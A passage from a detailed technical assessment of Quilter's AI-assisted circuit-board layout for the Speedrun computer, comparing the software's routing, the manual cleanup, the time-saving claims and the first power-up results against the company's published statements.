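Quilter later added physics rule checks, which its *Product Updates* describes as automatic tests that run on each layout after the software has generated it. For a bypass capacitor, they measure the distance to the pin and count the vias in between, according to *Introducing: Physics Rule Checks*. For a differential pair, they compare the two lengths and check for stretches where the gap between the traces widens. For a high-current net, they find any trace that would overheat.

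Several of these checks catch faults that an ordinary DRC misses, but the checks mostly measure geometry. Quilter explained on a help page, last updated around mid-2025, that most of them follow rules of thumb used by experienced engineers, and that full simulations of signals, power, interference and heat were not yet fully integrated. In its product summary, Quilter makes the much stronger claim that the engine evaluates thousands of candidates against "first-principles physics simulations". The help page is more specific and is the better guide to the software that laid out Speedrun later that year, unless Quilter integrated the simulations in the meantime.

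It is also unclear how many of the checks shape the training and how many only sort the results. Quilter says its software learns from them, but hasn't given their weights. It also hasn't published the network's design, the computing power used in training, or any measurement of how well its physics models agree with real boards. The number of practice boards is vague too. Nesterenko spoke of "millions and millions", and VentureBeat of billions of games. The boards Quilter has built are therefore the best public evidence that its score measures the right things.

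### The stated limits

In early 2024 Nesterenko said Quilter could handle boards with fewer than 2,000 pins and signals below 500 megahertz. In December 2025 VentureBeat reported figures of roughly 10,000 pins and 10 gigahertz. The most complex boards have more than 100,000 connections, and some radar works at 100 gigahertz. Nesterenko conceded that on some boards the software wouldn't make enough progress to justify the cleanup.

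Quilter's documentation is more cautious, recommending the software for boards with fewer than 5,000 pins, signals below 6 gigahertz, no more than 48 volts and no more than 10 amperes. The frequency limit comes from the quasi-static approximation, and the voltage limit exists because the software doesn't check for arcing between conductors. The documentation may give 5,000 pins rather than 10,000 because the software can lay out larger boards, but less reliably. Speedrun's 5,141 pins were spread over two boards, each with fewer than 5,000.

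The same page says that Quilter typically can't design boards as well as skilled humans. It suggests treating the software as a junior engineer whose main advantage is speed, and advises laying out very dense boards by hand.

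## What people prepared and what the software laid out

To judge Quilter's software by Speedrun, readers need to know how much of the layout the software did. People planned both boards, kept NXP's placement on the SOM, and repeatedly changed the program while it was routing that board. The software placed most of the baseboard's parts and drew most of the traces on both boards. Outsiders can check much of this in Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files*, which provides, for each board, the input to the software, its raw output, and the design that went to the factory.

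### The circuit and its parts

Quilter wanted to keep NXP's schematic unchanged so that any failure in the computer would be due to the layout. NXP had used Cadence Allegro, a professional design program whose files Quilter's software couldn't yet read, so the engineers first converted everything to Altium Designer.

Designers usually connect a pad to a broad copper area around it with narrow spokes, because a solid connection would carry heat away during soldering. NXP's baseboard file contained these spokes as ordinary traces, and some were left over after the conversion. *Case Study* (Mitra, 2026), an account from the manufacturer's side, reports that Sierra's engineers found one on the top layer, connected to nothing in use, and deleted it with Quilter's approval.

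The parts shortages forced Quilter to change the circuit slightly. The replacement USB-C connector needed a different footprint (the pattern of pads to which a part is soldered). The footprint Quilter downloaded had errors, which Sierra had to correct. The team removed the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module rather than redraw part of the schematic for a substitute. Quilter (2025) admits that it "should have checked sooner", but adds that nobody starting a new design would have picked parts that were out of stock.

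These changes don't do much harm to the experiment. Quilter had already built both boards from NXP's own layout, which confirmed that the circuit, the converted files and the parts worked.

### The floor plan

Ben Jordan, the former Altium engineer who had defended autorouters in 2018, prepared the design and submitted the jobs. On the baseboard, he first defined the outline, mounting holes and cutouts, then placed the connectors, buttons and switches, which have to line up with the case. The software treats every part already on the board as fixed and places only those the engineer left outside the outline.

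A human layout specialist would also receive the outline and the connector positions, but would often work out the floor plan themselves. For Speedrun, the engineers marked groups of related parts in the schematic, such as the parts of one 3.3-volt supply. Altium turned each group into a room, a region of the board reserved for those parts, and the engineers positioned the rooms by hand. They kept noisy power converters away from sensitive analogue circuits, put fast connections near the appropriate edges, and left lanes open for the traces between the main blocks. Quilter says that engineers control the floor plan and its software arranges the parts within it.

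Rooms solve part of the problem that Pfeil described in older routers, which had no access to the plans that designers made while placing parts. The engineers could record some of the plan in the file, so the software didn't have to come up with that part itself. Once a person has put the power converters at one end of the board and the audio circuits at the other, the program can't mix them up. Quilter says that its software placed more than 500 parts, but it arranged them inside areas that people had chosen.

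### Checking capacitors, pairs and power nets

After the upload, the software shows tables of what it has detected in the circuit, and the engineer corrects them before starting the job. Quilter calls this step circuit comprehension. It replaces the meeting in which an engineer explains a design to a layout specialist.

Bypass capacitors show why the step is needed. Suppose ten identical capacitors all connect the 3.3-volt net to ground. They are interchangeable in the list of nets, but each should sit beside a particular pin of a particular chip. A person can often tell which one from where the capacitor appears on the drawing. Quilter's software looks for capacitors drawn directly between a component's pin and ground, so the engineers made sure the schematic followed this pattern. The software then matched most of the capacitors correctly. Quilter warned in November 2025 that a couple of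 wrong matches can still occur, so the engineers checked every entry, because an undetected error could put a capacitor next to the wrong chip.

The software found differential pairs by their names, which end in _P for one half and _N for the other. The engineers confirmed the pairs and entered an impedance target for each group. They marked the high-current nets themselves and had the software generate polygons, the broad copper areas that carry power.

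They also flagged parts that need special treatment. A switching converter, for example, causes less interference when it is close to its inductor and capacitors, because rapidly changing current flows between them. The software's table listed which inductor and capacitors belonged to each converter. A similar table covered the crystals, which set the timing of the clocks, and the parts around each crystal.

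This review is far less work than drawing the board, and a human specialist would need most of the same information. But the software's result depended on the review, and an expert wrote the rules for Speedrun.

### The layer stack

The engineers defined eight layers for each board in Altium, to match what Sierra could make quickly. Quilter's software can choose a board's layers by trying the materials and structures that different manufacturers offer, but the engineers didn't use that option.

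In NXP's original processor board, only three of the eight layers carry signals. Three others are ground layers and two are power layers. The original baseboard has four signal layers, two ground layers and two power layers.

The fabrication notes, inherited from NXP, called for an insulating material named TU-768, which wasn't available from domestic suppliers, so Sierra later used VT-47 instead. Sierra also found that 3-mil traces on some inner layers were too fine for the specified copper, which weighed 1 ounce per square foot. Copper that thick needs traces at least 4 mils wide with gaps of 4.25 mils, Mitra explains, so Sierra halved the thickness. Both changes affect impedance, so trace widths calculated for the original stack may no longer be right. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), written with Sierra, advises engineers to get the real stack from the factory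 before routing starts.

### The baseboard run

Quilter gave its parallel runs different random starting points and somewhat different constraints. The baseboard candidate the engineers picked took about 27 hours to compute. In that time the software placed a little over 500 parts and routed about 2,000 pins, reaching 98.4 percent completion at a trace/space of 3.5 mils.

The missing 1.6 percent of 2,000 pins is about 32, but the number of missing traces may be a little smaller. If the 2,000 pins belonged to 500 nets, for example, the board would need 1,500 connections, and 24 of them would be missing.

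A single missing connection might disable a USB port or stop the computer from starting. The last connections also tend to be hard to route because copper already fills the easy paths. People had to complete them, and Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that all the manual editing of the baseboard took 12 hours.

Another candidate had reached about 99 percent, which would have left roughly 20 pins instead of 32. The engineers passed it over because it used 3-mil traces and gaps. Sierra could have made it, but Quilter wanted a baseboard that customers could order from ordinary factories, including low-cost ones such as JLCPCB. *Standard PCB Capabilities Compared* (Zheng, 2026), published by a JLCPCB competitor, gives JLCPCB's standard limit for multilayer boards as 3.5 mils, with 3 mils allowed only in the fanout under dense chips.

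The choice seems sensible. An engineer was going to edit the board anyway, and connecting about a dozen more pins by hand was little extra work for a design that far more factories could make.

The finished baseboard may not have kept this advantage. Quilter's 2026 article with Sierra gives its trace/space as 3 mils on the outer layers and 3.25 on the inner ones. Mitra's specifications say 3.5, but the 3-mil inner traces that Sierra found too fine for the copper were probably on the baseboard, since NXP's original has 1-ounce copper on the baseboard's inner signal layers and half-ounce copper on the processor board's single inner signal layer. The finer traces might have been introduced during the manual edits, or when somebody adjusted widths to meet an impedance target. If the article's figures are right, the board that Sierra built was outside JLCPCB's standard limit. JLCPCB could still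 have offered its more advanced process, which its *Rigid PCB Capabilities* rates at 3 mils.

According to Quilter's November account, the team had planned to build only the SOM and ran the baseboard "just for fun" near the end of the project. The baseboard did well without any extra effort. It was the easier of the two boards, but it is better evidence of what the software could do with a board its developers hadn't spent months working on.

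### The SOM runs

If about 2,000 of the 5,141 pins were on the baseboard, the other 3,100 or so were on the SOM, which was a smaller board. Quilter made the job easier in two ways.

People decided where every part went by keeping the placement from NXP's original design. NXP's engineers had already routed all the connections with the parts in those positions, so Quilter's software started from an arrangement known to work.

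An engineer also routed part of the fanout by hand before each job began, covering the most delicate escape routes. The software still had to route the dense wiring beyond the fanout, tune the lengths and create the power areas. Quilter's articles don't include the number of contacts the engineer handled. Someone could count them in the input file and check whether the completion figure includes any of the hand-drawn copper.

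The early results were poor even with this help. The software completed 60 to 70 percent of the routing, which would leave between 900 and 1,300 of the 3,100 pins unconnected. Most differential pairs failed. The layouts had no length tuning and lacked the high-current nets and their copper areas.

The team then ran the SOM every night, looked at the result, and changed the algorithms before the next run. Eventually a job of just over 15 hours reached 98.7 percent completion at 2 mils, with about 40 pins left. The board appears in Sierra's records as QSOM-IMX8-98.7, apparently named after that figure.

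The layout had no design rule check (DRC) violations, but the check covered only the copper already drawn. The length tuning was incomplete because the software did not account for the delay that vias add. The manual edits to the system-on-module (SOM) took 26.5 hours.

The developers improved the program nightly using the same board whose result they later announced, so the 98.7 percent figure doesn't predict how the program would do on its first attempt at another board this dense. The early 60 to 70 percent may better reflect the software as it was when the project started. Some of the improvements were probably general, as the baseboard's good result suggests, but it's impossible to tell how many from the SOM alone.

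### What finer copper cost

NXP's layout of the processor board used traces and gaps of about 3.2 mils. When Quilter's software had to work at 3 mils, it completed only about 96 percent of the routing and left roughly 125 pins unconnected. This is the project's most direct comparison with human routing, and the human routing was clearly better. The software fell short even though it had slightly finer traces than NXP, the same placement, a partial fanout from an engineer and no Wi-Fi module to connect.

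A lane 100 mils wide can hold 15 traces at 3.2 mils, counting the gaps between them and at both sides, or 24 at 2 mils. The extra space from going down to 2 mils raised the completion rate and left room for the wiggles that adjust the timing of the memory signals.

The engineers therefore made opposite choices on the two boards:

| Candidate | Trace/space | Completion | Unconnected pins, roughly | Decision |
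|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 3.5 mil | 98.4% | 32 | Chosen |
| Baseboard | 3 mil | 99% | 20 | Rejected |
| SOM | 2 mil | 98.7% | 40 | Chosen |
| SOM | 3 mil | 96% | 125 | Rejected |

Using finer copper on the baseboard would have saved the engineers manual work on about 12 pins. On the SOM, it saved them work on about 85 pins, in an area so crowded that adding one trace by hand might have meant moving several others.

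Narrower traces are harder to manufacture accurately. Factories normally start with a full sheet of copper and etch away what they don't need. The chemical etches sideways as well as down, so the finished width can be off by about half a mil. That is 8 percent of a 6-mil trace, 16 percent of a 3.2-mil trace and 25 percent of a 2-mil trace. Errors as large as 25 percent upset the impedance and force the factory to scrap more boards.

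For the SOM, Sierra used the modified semi-additive process (mSAP) instead. The factory starts with a very thin layer of copper, uses light to define where the traces will go, and then plates more copper only there. This controls the width to within about 0.1 mil, or 5 percent of a 2-mil trace. Sierra sells three levels of fineness, with minimums of 4, 3 and 2 mils. NXP's 3.2 mils would fit the middle level, but the SOM needed the finest.

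The holes became harder to make as well. NXP's guide says that ordinary drilled and plated vias are enough for the processor and that high-density interconnect (HDI), a more expensive type of board with very small laser-drilled vias, "is not needed". Quilter's layout also used only vias that went straight through the board, but some were just 3.5 mils from other copper. A mechanical drill can wander by 2 mils, the layers can shift by another 2, and the plating can add about 1.5. These errors total 5.5 mils, enough for a hole to hit the neighbouring copper. Sierra therefore asked to replace the mechanically drilled holes with stacks of laser-drilled vias.

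Stacked vias take time because the factory has to build the board in stages, pressing, drilling and plating each one before adding the next. Sierra Circuits' *Ultra-HDI PCB Manufacturing Using mSAP Technology* gives a typical lead time of one week per pressing for boards with 2-mil features, whereas Sierra made the bare baseboards in three days. Sierra limits these 2-mil boards to 6 by 6 inches. JLCPCB can't make boards with features that small because its finest process stops at 2.7 mils.

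Narrower traces also have higher impedance if nothing else changes. On the SOM's outer layers, traces meant to have an impedance of 50 ohms came out at 62, which is 24 percent too high; NXP's guide allows 10 percent. Where a 50-ohm path meets a 62-ohm one, about 11 percent of the signal's voltage reflects. Quilter attributes the deviation to the overall demands on the layer stack, not to trace width alone. It accepted the deviation because outer layers are hard to control and because, in its view, the memory depends much more on matched delays than on exact impedance. The article gives the SOM's final trace/space as 2.2 mils in one place and 2 mils in others, but the difference has little effect here.

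Quilter says it paid Sierra's standard commercial rates but doesn't give the amounts. For a batch of ten prototypes, a more expensive process can easily be worth it if it saves an engineer weeks of work. For a product made by the hundred thousand, the customer would pay for the finer copper on every unit, while NXP's human designers did the extra work once. Quilter listed closing this gap as future work.

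### Adding up the software's share

The software placed an estimated 60 percent or so of the computer's 843 parts, a little over 500. All of them were on the baseboard, which was the easier board, and none were on the SOM. The estimate may be slightly high, because Mitra gives 500 as the baseboard's entire part count, and that may include the connectors and switches that the engineers fixed in advance.

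The software's share of the routing was much larger. If the completion rates apply to pins, it connected about 5,070 of the 5,141, or 98.6 percent, minus whatever the engineer had already routed in the SOM's fanout. This figure counts connections in the raw output, some of which engineers later moved or redrew.

Quilter's project page is less exact than its detailed articles. It describes the whole computer as "placed and routed by Quilter" and gives the layout time as 27 hours, which covers only the baseboard's run. The SOM's final job took another 15 hours, for a total of 42 hours of computing, though the two could have run at the same time. None of these figures includes the earlier nightly SOM runs.

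The page also credits "a single engineer" with designing the computer. One engineer may well have prepared the boards and submitted the jobs, but on the SOM a team of developers was rewriting the software between attempts. The work divided as follows:

| Task | Baseboard | SOM |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit and schematic | NXP; Quilter's engineers swapped unavailable parts | NXP; Quilter's engineers removed the Wi-Fi module |
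| Conversion from Cadence to Altium | Engineers | Engineers |
| Outline and fixed parts | Engineers | Engineers, following NXP |
| Floor plan | Engineers, using rooms | NXP's original placement |
| Position of each remaining part | Software, a little over 500 parts | NXP's original placement |
| Layer stack | Engineers, with changes by Sierra | Engineers, with changes by Sierra |
| Capacitors and differential pairs | Software detected them; engineers checked | Software detected them; engineers checked |
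| Impedance targets and high-current nets | Engineers | Engineers |
| Fanout under dense chips | No separate manual step reported | Engineer did part, software the rest |
| Main routing | Software, 98.4% at 3.5 mil in about 27 hours | Software, 98.7% at 2 mil in about 15 hours |
| Changes to the algorithms for this board | None reported | Quilter's developers, between nightly runs |
| Choice of candidate | Engineers | Engineers |
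| Missing connections and other edits | Engineers, 12 hours | Engineers, 26.5 hours |

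## Manual cleanup and the claimed time saving

Engineers spent 38.5 hours editing the software's two layouts before Sierra could build the boards. Some of the edits corrected for a fault in the software. Quilter compares the 38.5 hours with the 428 hours that professional designers quoted for laying out the same boards by hand, about eleven times as long. The saving was probably large, but this comparison leaves out a good deal of human work.

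### What the engineers changed

Much of the manual cleanup went into the copper that carries power. The software could draw broad areas of it, but Quilter says its engineers wanted larger ones "for comfort". They also widened the copper on some high-current nets. On a crowded board, signal traces already occupy the space around a power area, so the engineers had to shift those traces and reroute small regions before they could enlarge the area.

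A rough calculation shows the benefit of widening the copper. In copper that weighs half an ounce per square foot, a square of any size has a resistance of about one thousandth of an ohm between opposite sides, so a power area three times as long as it is wide has about three thousandths. At the 2.2 amperes that the processor's cores can draw, this area loses 6.6 millivolts of the 17 that NXP allows. Doubling the width halves the loss to 3.3 millivolts. Both versions meet the limit in this example, so the wider one only adds margin. If the software's copper on Speedrun was similar, "comfort" is a fair word for the change, but it's hard to tell because Quilter hasn't published voltage calculations for the layouts before and after cleanup.

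The order of the work probably made these edits slower. Altium's account of a module with a related NXP processor describes a designer who draws the power copper first and leaves length tuning until the end, because the wiggles that lengthen traces tend to fill whatever space remains. Speedrun's engineers enlarged the power areas after the software had drawn most of the signals and tuned the length of some.

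The engineers also moved some parts on the baseboard. Quilter gives the example of L102, an inductor (a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field) for one of the power converters. The engineers wanted it right beside its converter, so they had to move several other parts out of the way and then make room again for the traces. Before the run, they had checked a table that matched each converter with its inductor, so the software probably had the information it needed. It still put L102 farther away than they wanted.

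Quilter's descriptions of the edits differ. Its project page says that cleanup was limited to power copper, clusters of vias and minor footprint swaps, with "no rip-ups". Its longer article on cleanup describes moved parts and rerouted regions, and is more believable. Even that article doesn't list the missing connections among the main tasks, although the software had left roughly 70 pins unconnected across the two boards and someone had to connect them.

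Quilter says the cleanup was "not a rescue operation", and its pictures of each copper layer before and after cleanup show broadly the same design. But nobody built the software's layouts with only the missing connections added, which would have shown how many of the other edits the computer needed to work.

### The delay of a via

The engineers spent a significant part of the cleanup on length tuning, correcting an error by the software. It had tuned the traces without including the time a signal spends inside a via. When the engineers included that time, several traces on the SOM missed their targets.

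Speedrun's memory ran at its full 3 billion transfers a second, according to Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), so each bit lasted about 333 picoseconds.

SPEEDBIRD, an engineer on NXP's support forum who was designing a board with the same processor and type of memory, suggested a rule of thumb that a signal takes 6.7 picoseconds to travel one millimetre. At that rate, a trace that is 5 mm too long delays its signal by 33.5 picoseconds, or a tenth of the duration of a bit. The memory has to read each bit during the short time when the voltage is steady. Noise and reflections already shorten that time, and late signals shorten it further. NXP's limit for a data line is 10 picoseconds either way, so the delay from a 5 mm mismatch is more than three times the limit.

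A via adds to this because the signal also has to travel through the thickness of the board. According to Mitra, the fabrication notes specified boards 47 mils (about 1.2 mm) thick. If a signal moves through a via about as fast as along a trace, it takes 8 picoseconds to go from the top of the board to the bottom, and another 8 to come back up through a second via.

| Difference between two data lines | Extra delay | Share of one bit |
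|---|---|---|
| 5 mm more trace | 33.5 ps | 10% |
| 5 mm more trace and one via | 41.5 ps | 12% |
| 5 mm more trace and two vias | 49.5 ps | 15% |

The same error matters even when the traces are equal in length. Suppose one line stays on the top layer while another goes to the bottom layer and back. A program that ignores vias treats them as matched, but the second signal arrives 16 picoseconds late, which is outside NXP's limit. To fix this, the engineer has to add about 2.4 mm of wiggles to the first trace, and to any others in the group whose signals arrive too early. The error would cancel out if every line in the group used the same kind of via between the same layers, but on a dense board they often can't.

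Another designer on the forum, okamotosatoshi, asked whether data lines had to match within 1 picosecond, as they do in an example from NXP's guide. An NXP employee answered that 10 was enough but 1 was best. A single uncounted via through the whole board would add a mismatch of 8 picoseconds, which is most of the 10-picosecond tolerance.

Vias are only one reason why traces of equal length can have different delays. SPEEDBIRD made every memory trace 868 mils long, about 22 mm, and spread the traces over three layers. NXP's employee confirmed that signals travel more slowly on the inner layer. If they were 10 percent slower, for example, they would arrive about 15 picoseconds late.

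Accounting for via delays is standard practice. Texas Instruments tells designers to include them, calculated from an accurate layer structure, and NXP advises keeping the distance a signal travels inside a via short. Texas Instruments also notes that its memory controllers can correct some of the mismatch on each line, so a board outside the ideal range won't necessarily fail.

Quilter's list of future improvements in December 2025 included a delay model that accounts for vias. In October 2026 the feature table on Quilter's home page, *Physics-Driven AI That Automates PCB Layout*, still listed length matching as "in development" and automatic fanout under dense chips as in beta. The tuning on Speedrun's SOM was therefore probably ahead of what ordinary customers could use, so a customer with a similar board might need more than 26.5 hours of cleanup.

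### 38.5 hours against 428

The comparison for each board is as follows:

| Board | Quoted manual layout | Cleanup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 hours | 12 hours | 19.8 |
| SOM | 190 hours | 26.5 hours | 7.2 |
| Both | 428 hours | 38.5 hours | 11.1 |

Quilter compares the 38.5 hours its engineers worked with an estimate of 428 hours for a manual layout that nobody carried out. Quilter sent the designs to professionals, who quoted the hours and expected the job to take more than two months. It hasn't named them or published the quotes. A quote can include a safety margin and time for revisions, but a real job can also overrun. If manual layout had taken 30 percent less time than quoted, the overall ratio would be about 8. If it had taken 30 percent more, the ratio would be about 14.

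It is also unclear what work the designers included in their quotes. They quoted fewer hours for the SOM than for the baseboard, although the SOM is much denser and probably has about 50% more pins. They may have expected to reuse NXP's placement, as Quilter did, which would make the SOM comparison fairly even. If they expected to place more than 300 parts from scratch, the quote covers a large task that Quilter's software never attempted. Quilter's article on cleanup calls the 428 hours "manual routing", but its article on preparation calls them manual layout, which includes placement.

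At 40 hours a week, 428 hours is just under 11 weeks of work for one designer. The press release that I-Connect007 published says such a job traditionally takes "an entire engineering team months", with several rounds of redesign. Quilter's own quotes describe a much smaller job.

Nesterenko told VentureBeat that Quilter would charge roughly as much as a human layout specialist for the same number of pins, and that customers would choose it for speed. A customer who pays that price and then has an engineer spend a week on cleanup may not save any money on the layout itself, but would benefit from having the board earlier.

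### The work outside the 38.5 hours

The 38.5-hour figure is the sum of the two cleanup times, though Quilter's project page labels it "human design hours" and VentureBeat reported it as all the human labour the project required. It doesn't include the conversion from Cadence to Altium, the floor plan, the grouping of parts in the schematic or the review of the software's tables. Quilter hasn't said how long any of these took. Engineers also had to compare the candidate layouts and choose one for each board.

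Quilter argues that a human layout specialist would need much the same preparation. That's a reasonable point, and it means that preparation belongs on both sides of the comparison. But the ratio still falls, because the same number of hours makes a much bigger difference to 38.5 than to 428. With 20 or 40 hours as assumed values, the ratios are:

| Assumed preparation | Counted only for Quilter | Counted for both |
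|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 hours | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 40 hours | 5.5 | 6.0 |

So a plausible amount of preparation could cut the ratio almost in half, but the number of hours saved would change much less. It would stay at 389.5 if both sides needed the same preparation, and fall to about 350 if only Quilter's side needed the full 40 hours.

A designer quoting for the whole layout would have included the fanout on the SOM, which Quilter's engineer drew by hand. The cleanup time, as Quilter describes it, excludes this work because the engineer did it before the software ran. Placement on the SOM took Quilter almost no work, because NXP's engineers had done it years earlier. A company designing a new processor board would have to pay someone to place the components or let the software do it, which Quilter chose not to do.

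The largest omission is the time developers spent working on the algorithms between the SOM's nightly runs. Quilter hasn't published those hours either, but three developers working for ten weeks would put in 1,200 hours, nearly three times the manual quote. If the improvements also help with later boards, it would be unfair to count all of that time against Speedrun, since companies don't charge a tool's development to its first user. But it's fair to exclude all of it only if the next dense board won't need the developers' help.

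The baseboard, for which Quilter reports no special development, is therefore the better guide to what a customer might save. If preparing that board took 20 hours, the total would be 32 hours, against a quote of 238. That is still more than seven times faster, but far less than the factor of 20 that Quilter advertises.

Sierra's engineers made more changes after the cleanup, besides those to the copper and the faulty footprints. Mitra reports that they added missing openings in the solder mask, the coating that keeps solder off the rest of the board, and corrected marks that showed the wrong pad as pin 1. A wrong mark can lead the assembler to mount a chip the wrong way round. These mistakes make little difference to the comparison because Quilter's router didn't cause them and a factory would check a manual layout too.

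Quilter answers critics of the cleanup by arguing that the alternative to 38.5 hours of cleanup was 428 hours of manual layout, since no method would have produced the boards without human work. This is a good answer to the old complaint that fixing an autorouter's output takes longer than routing by hand. Even if manual layout had really taken only half the quoted time, 214 hours, and preparation had taken 40 hours, Quilter's engineers would have needed less than 40 percent as much time. The undisclosed work on the fanout would have to be very large to reverse that.

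The answer is a weaker defence of the layouts themselves. A layout can save much time and still contain errors that only an expert would find. The engineers who corrected the memory timing knew that vias add delay and checked for it. A less experienced customer might have accepted the software's trace lengths, then used the time saved to debug an unreliable memory connection.

### What "one week" means

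In the press release, Quilter defined the week as the time from a schematic to files ready for manufacture. The 38.5 hours fill almost five eight-hour days. If the SOM's 15-hour run overlapped with the baseboard's, the software needed the 27 hours that Quilter gives for the whole computer. An engineer who started both runs on a Saturday morning would have the results by Sunday afternoon and could finish the cleanup the following Friday.

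So the claim just about holds if the preparation is already done. Another 20 hours of preparation would add two and a half working days, and 40 hours would add a working week. The claim also covers only the final, successful runs, not the earlier attempts at the SOM.

Manufacturing took additional time. According to Quilter, Sierra delivered the baseboards in the six days it had quoted, but the SOM "ran a bit longer" because of its 2-mil copper. Quilter doesn't say how many days the SOM took. The computer needs both boards, so the whole process must have taken at least about two weeks from the start of layout.

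VentureBeat reported that the time from schematic to fabricated boards had fallen from 11 weeks to one. That can't be right, since the easier board alone spent six days at Sierra. TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs* likewise said that the AI had "built" the computer in a week.

Quilter's home page gives a more realistic calendar for a typical board. The finished board arrives in the sixth week with manual layout and in the third with Quilter. The wait falls by about half, a much smaller reduction than in working hours, because manufacturing takes the same time either way.

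For Speedrun the improvement was probably greater, because the manual layout would have taken so long. The total would fall from about 12 weeks to 2 if manufacturing took one week, and from about 14 to 4 if it took three. These figures assume that a manually designed board would take just as long to manufacture. However, the software needed finer copper on the SOM than NXP's designers did, which may have slowed manufacturing and offset some of the time Quilter saved.

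## First power-up and what it tested

Speedrun's boards worked the first time Quilter's engineers powered them up. The computer booted Linux with its memory at full speed, and later ran games and video calls. A serious fault in the power, clock or memory wiring would have prevented this, so the layout works, at least with the engineers' edits. A clean boot is much weaker evidence of margin, meaning how far the computer is from failing.

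### What Quilter had tested beforehand

Quilter had practised on the boards it built earlier from NXP's own layout. Its engineers used them to check the circuit and the parts and to learn how to load Linux, and Quilter gives those boards much of the credit for the smooth start.

According to Quilter, the engineers then tested the new baseboards with a processor module from NXP's kit. They knew the module was good, so almost any fault would have been on the baseboard. The baseboards passed, so when the new SOMs came, the engineers could plug them into working baseboards, and a new fault would most likely have been on the SOM. The session Quilter describes as the moment of truth was therefore the first power-up of the SOMs, but not of the baseboards.

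### From power to a login prompt

Ben Jordan opened the box in a garage lab while a colleague watched over Google Meet. The SOM fitted cleanly into the baseboard, which a slightly misplaced connector or a tall part under the module could have prevented. But the engineers had positioned the baseboard's connectors themselves and kept NXP's placement of parts on the SOM, so the fit hardly tested Quilter's software.

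The computer then powered up without smoke, a short circuit or a brownout, a drop in voltage that can reset the processor. Power copper touching ground copper would have caused a short, and a long, thin supply path could have caused a brownout. A single missing trace might also have stopped the computer. One chip on the SOM provides most of the processor's supply voltages, and NXP warns that the whole chip will malfunction if almost any of its outputs lacks its inductor and capacitor. The supplies also have to turn on in the right order. The wrong order can cause excessive current, prevent the processor from booting or, in the worst case, destroy it.

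The processor then entered USB download mode. When the processor starts, it runs a small program stored permanently inside the chip. According to NXP, if that program finds no bootable system, it waits for another computer to send one over USB. To reach this mode, the board needs steady power supplies, a working clock and a USB connection. NXP asks for short traces between the processor and the crystal that sets its clock, with solid ground underneath, because a badly connected crystal may not start. The reset signal must also keep the processor from starting until the last power supply is ready. A broken or swapped USB trace would have kept the other computer from detecting the board. None of this uses the main memory, so a SOM whose memory wiring didn't work could still have passed.

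The engineers sent a full Linux image over USB and wrote it to the eMMC storage without disconnects or retries. Badly matched USB traces or mistimed storage lines could have interrupted the transfer. This step probably also needed the main memory to work, although Quilter discusses memory only in the next step. The processor's internal memory is too small for the whole job, so the flashing program normally sends a small loader first, which has to start the main memory before it can accept the rest.

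Jordan then switched the computer to normal boot. The small loader ran from storage, set up the memory and started U-Boot, the program that loads Linux. The memory reached its full 3 billion transfers a second without falling back to a lower speed. A bad memory layout usually shows up during this set-up. In *DDR Stress Test on custom i.MX8MP board using J-Link Plus V10*, a post on NXP's forum, a designer with a related processor shows a log that reaches the memory set-up and ends with "Training FAILED". A single open data line, severe crosstalk or a fast trace over a gap in the ground sheet can cause this failure. So can a missing connection to the 240-ohm resistor that the processor uses as a reference to calibrate its memory drivers. Wrong software settings can produce the same message, so it doesn't by itself prove that the layout is at fault.

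Finally, Linux started without warnings and showed a login prompt. VentureBeat identifies the system as Debian, a common version of Linux. The engineers logged in, and the system expanded its file system to fill the 32 GB of storage. Linux uses far more memory than a boot loader and starts the drivers for many other parts. A board with marginal memory can pass the earlier steps and then crash at random at this stage.

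### What memory training can hide

During memory training, the controller adjusts itself to a particular board. A bit's voltage is steady for only part of its 333 picoseconds, so the controller has to find a good moment to read it. It sends known patterns, reads them at slightly different moments, and records which moments give the right answer. It then chooses a moment near the middle of the range that worked. More thorough training also varies the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1.

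The following values are invented, with times counted from the start of a bit:

| Data line | Reads correctly between | Chosen moment | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well routed | 100 and 240 ps | 170 ps | 70 ps |
| Arrives 40 ps late | 140 and 280 ps | 210 ps | 70 ps |
| On time but noisy | 150 and 190 ps | 170 ps | 20 ps |
| Badly routed | Never | None | Training fails |

The second line is well outside NXP's 10-picosecond routing tolerance, but training corrects for it completely. The noisy line also passes, because the controller only has to find one moment that works. If heat or a dip in the supply voltage later shifted the timing by 25 picoseconds, the noisy line would start returning wrong data, while the first two would keep working. Even so, a computer with any mix of the first three lines would boot in the same way. The same principle applies to real controllers, though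 they have a limited range of adjustment and can't always correct each line separately.

Quilter acknowledges that training compensates for small imperfections, but argues that it can't correct fundamentally wrong routing. That's right, so the full-speed boot is a meaningful result. But the boot doesn't show whether the engineers needed to retune the traces for via delays by hand, since training might have compensated for errors of that size.

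The new layout ran with the memory settings that NXP supplies for its own kit, at least in the firmware version Quilter has made public. Quilter's firmware recipe on GitHub changes only the logo and the model name in U-Boot. Working without adjusted memory settings counts in the layout's favour, because a new board differs electrically from NXP's reference board and may need different ones. When memory training fails, NXP's *i.MX8MSCALE DDR Tool User's Guide* (2018) recommends changing how strongly the chips drive the signals or how they terminate them, which can sometimes save a board.

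Measuring the margin takes a separate test. NXP recommends that engineers set up and test a new board's memory before moving on to the boot loader and Linux. The test program trains the memory and then runs a stress test, which can repeat all night. It can also raise the memory's clock. Going from 1,500 to 1,550 megahertz shortens each bit by about 11 picoseconds, so a board that fails at the higher speed had little margin. For a newer processor in the family, NXP's *Config Tool for i.MX DDR Test Tool* describes software that draws an eye diagram for each of the 32 data lines without special equipment. The diagram shows the range of timings and voltages at which a line reads correctly. Quilter listed margin measurements for Speedrun's fast signals as future work.

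### Running real software

After the boot, the engineers had the computer take in video from a camera, pass it through memory and show a 1080p picture while somebody used the desktop and a remote connection ran over gigabit Ethernet. Quilter saw no resets, slowdowns, display interruptions or network stalls. This tested the power supply harder than booting to a login prompt, because a processor, graphics unit and memory that work separately can still pull the voltage too low when they are busy together.

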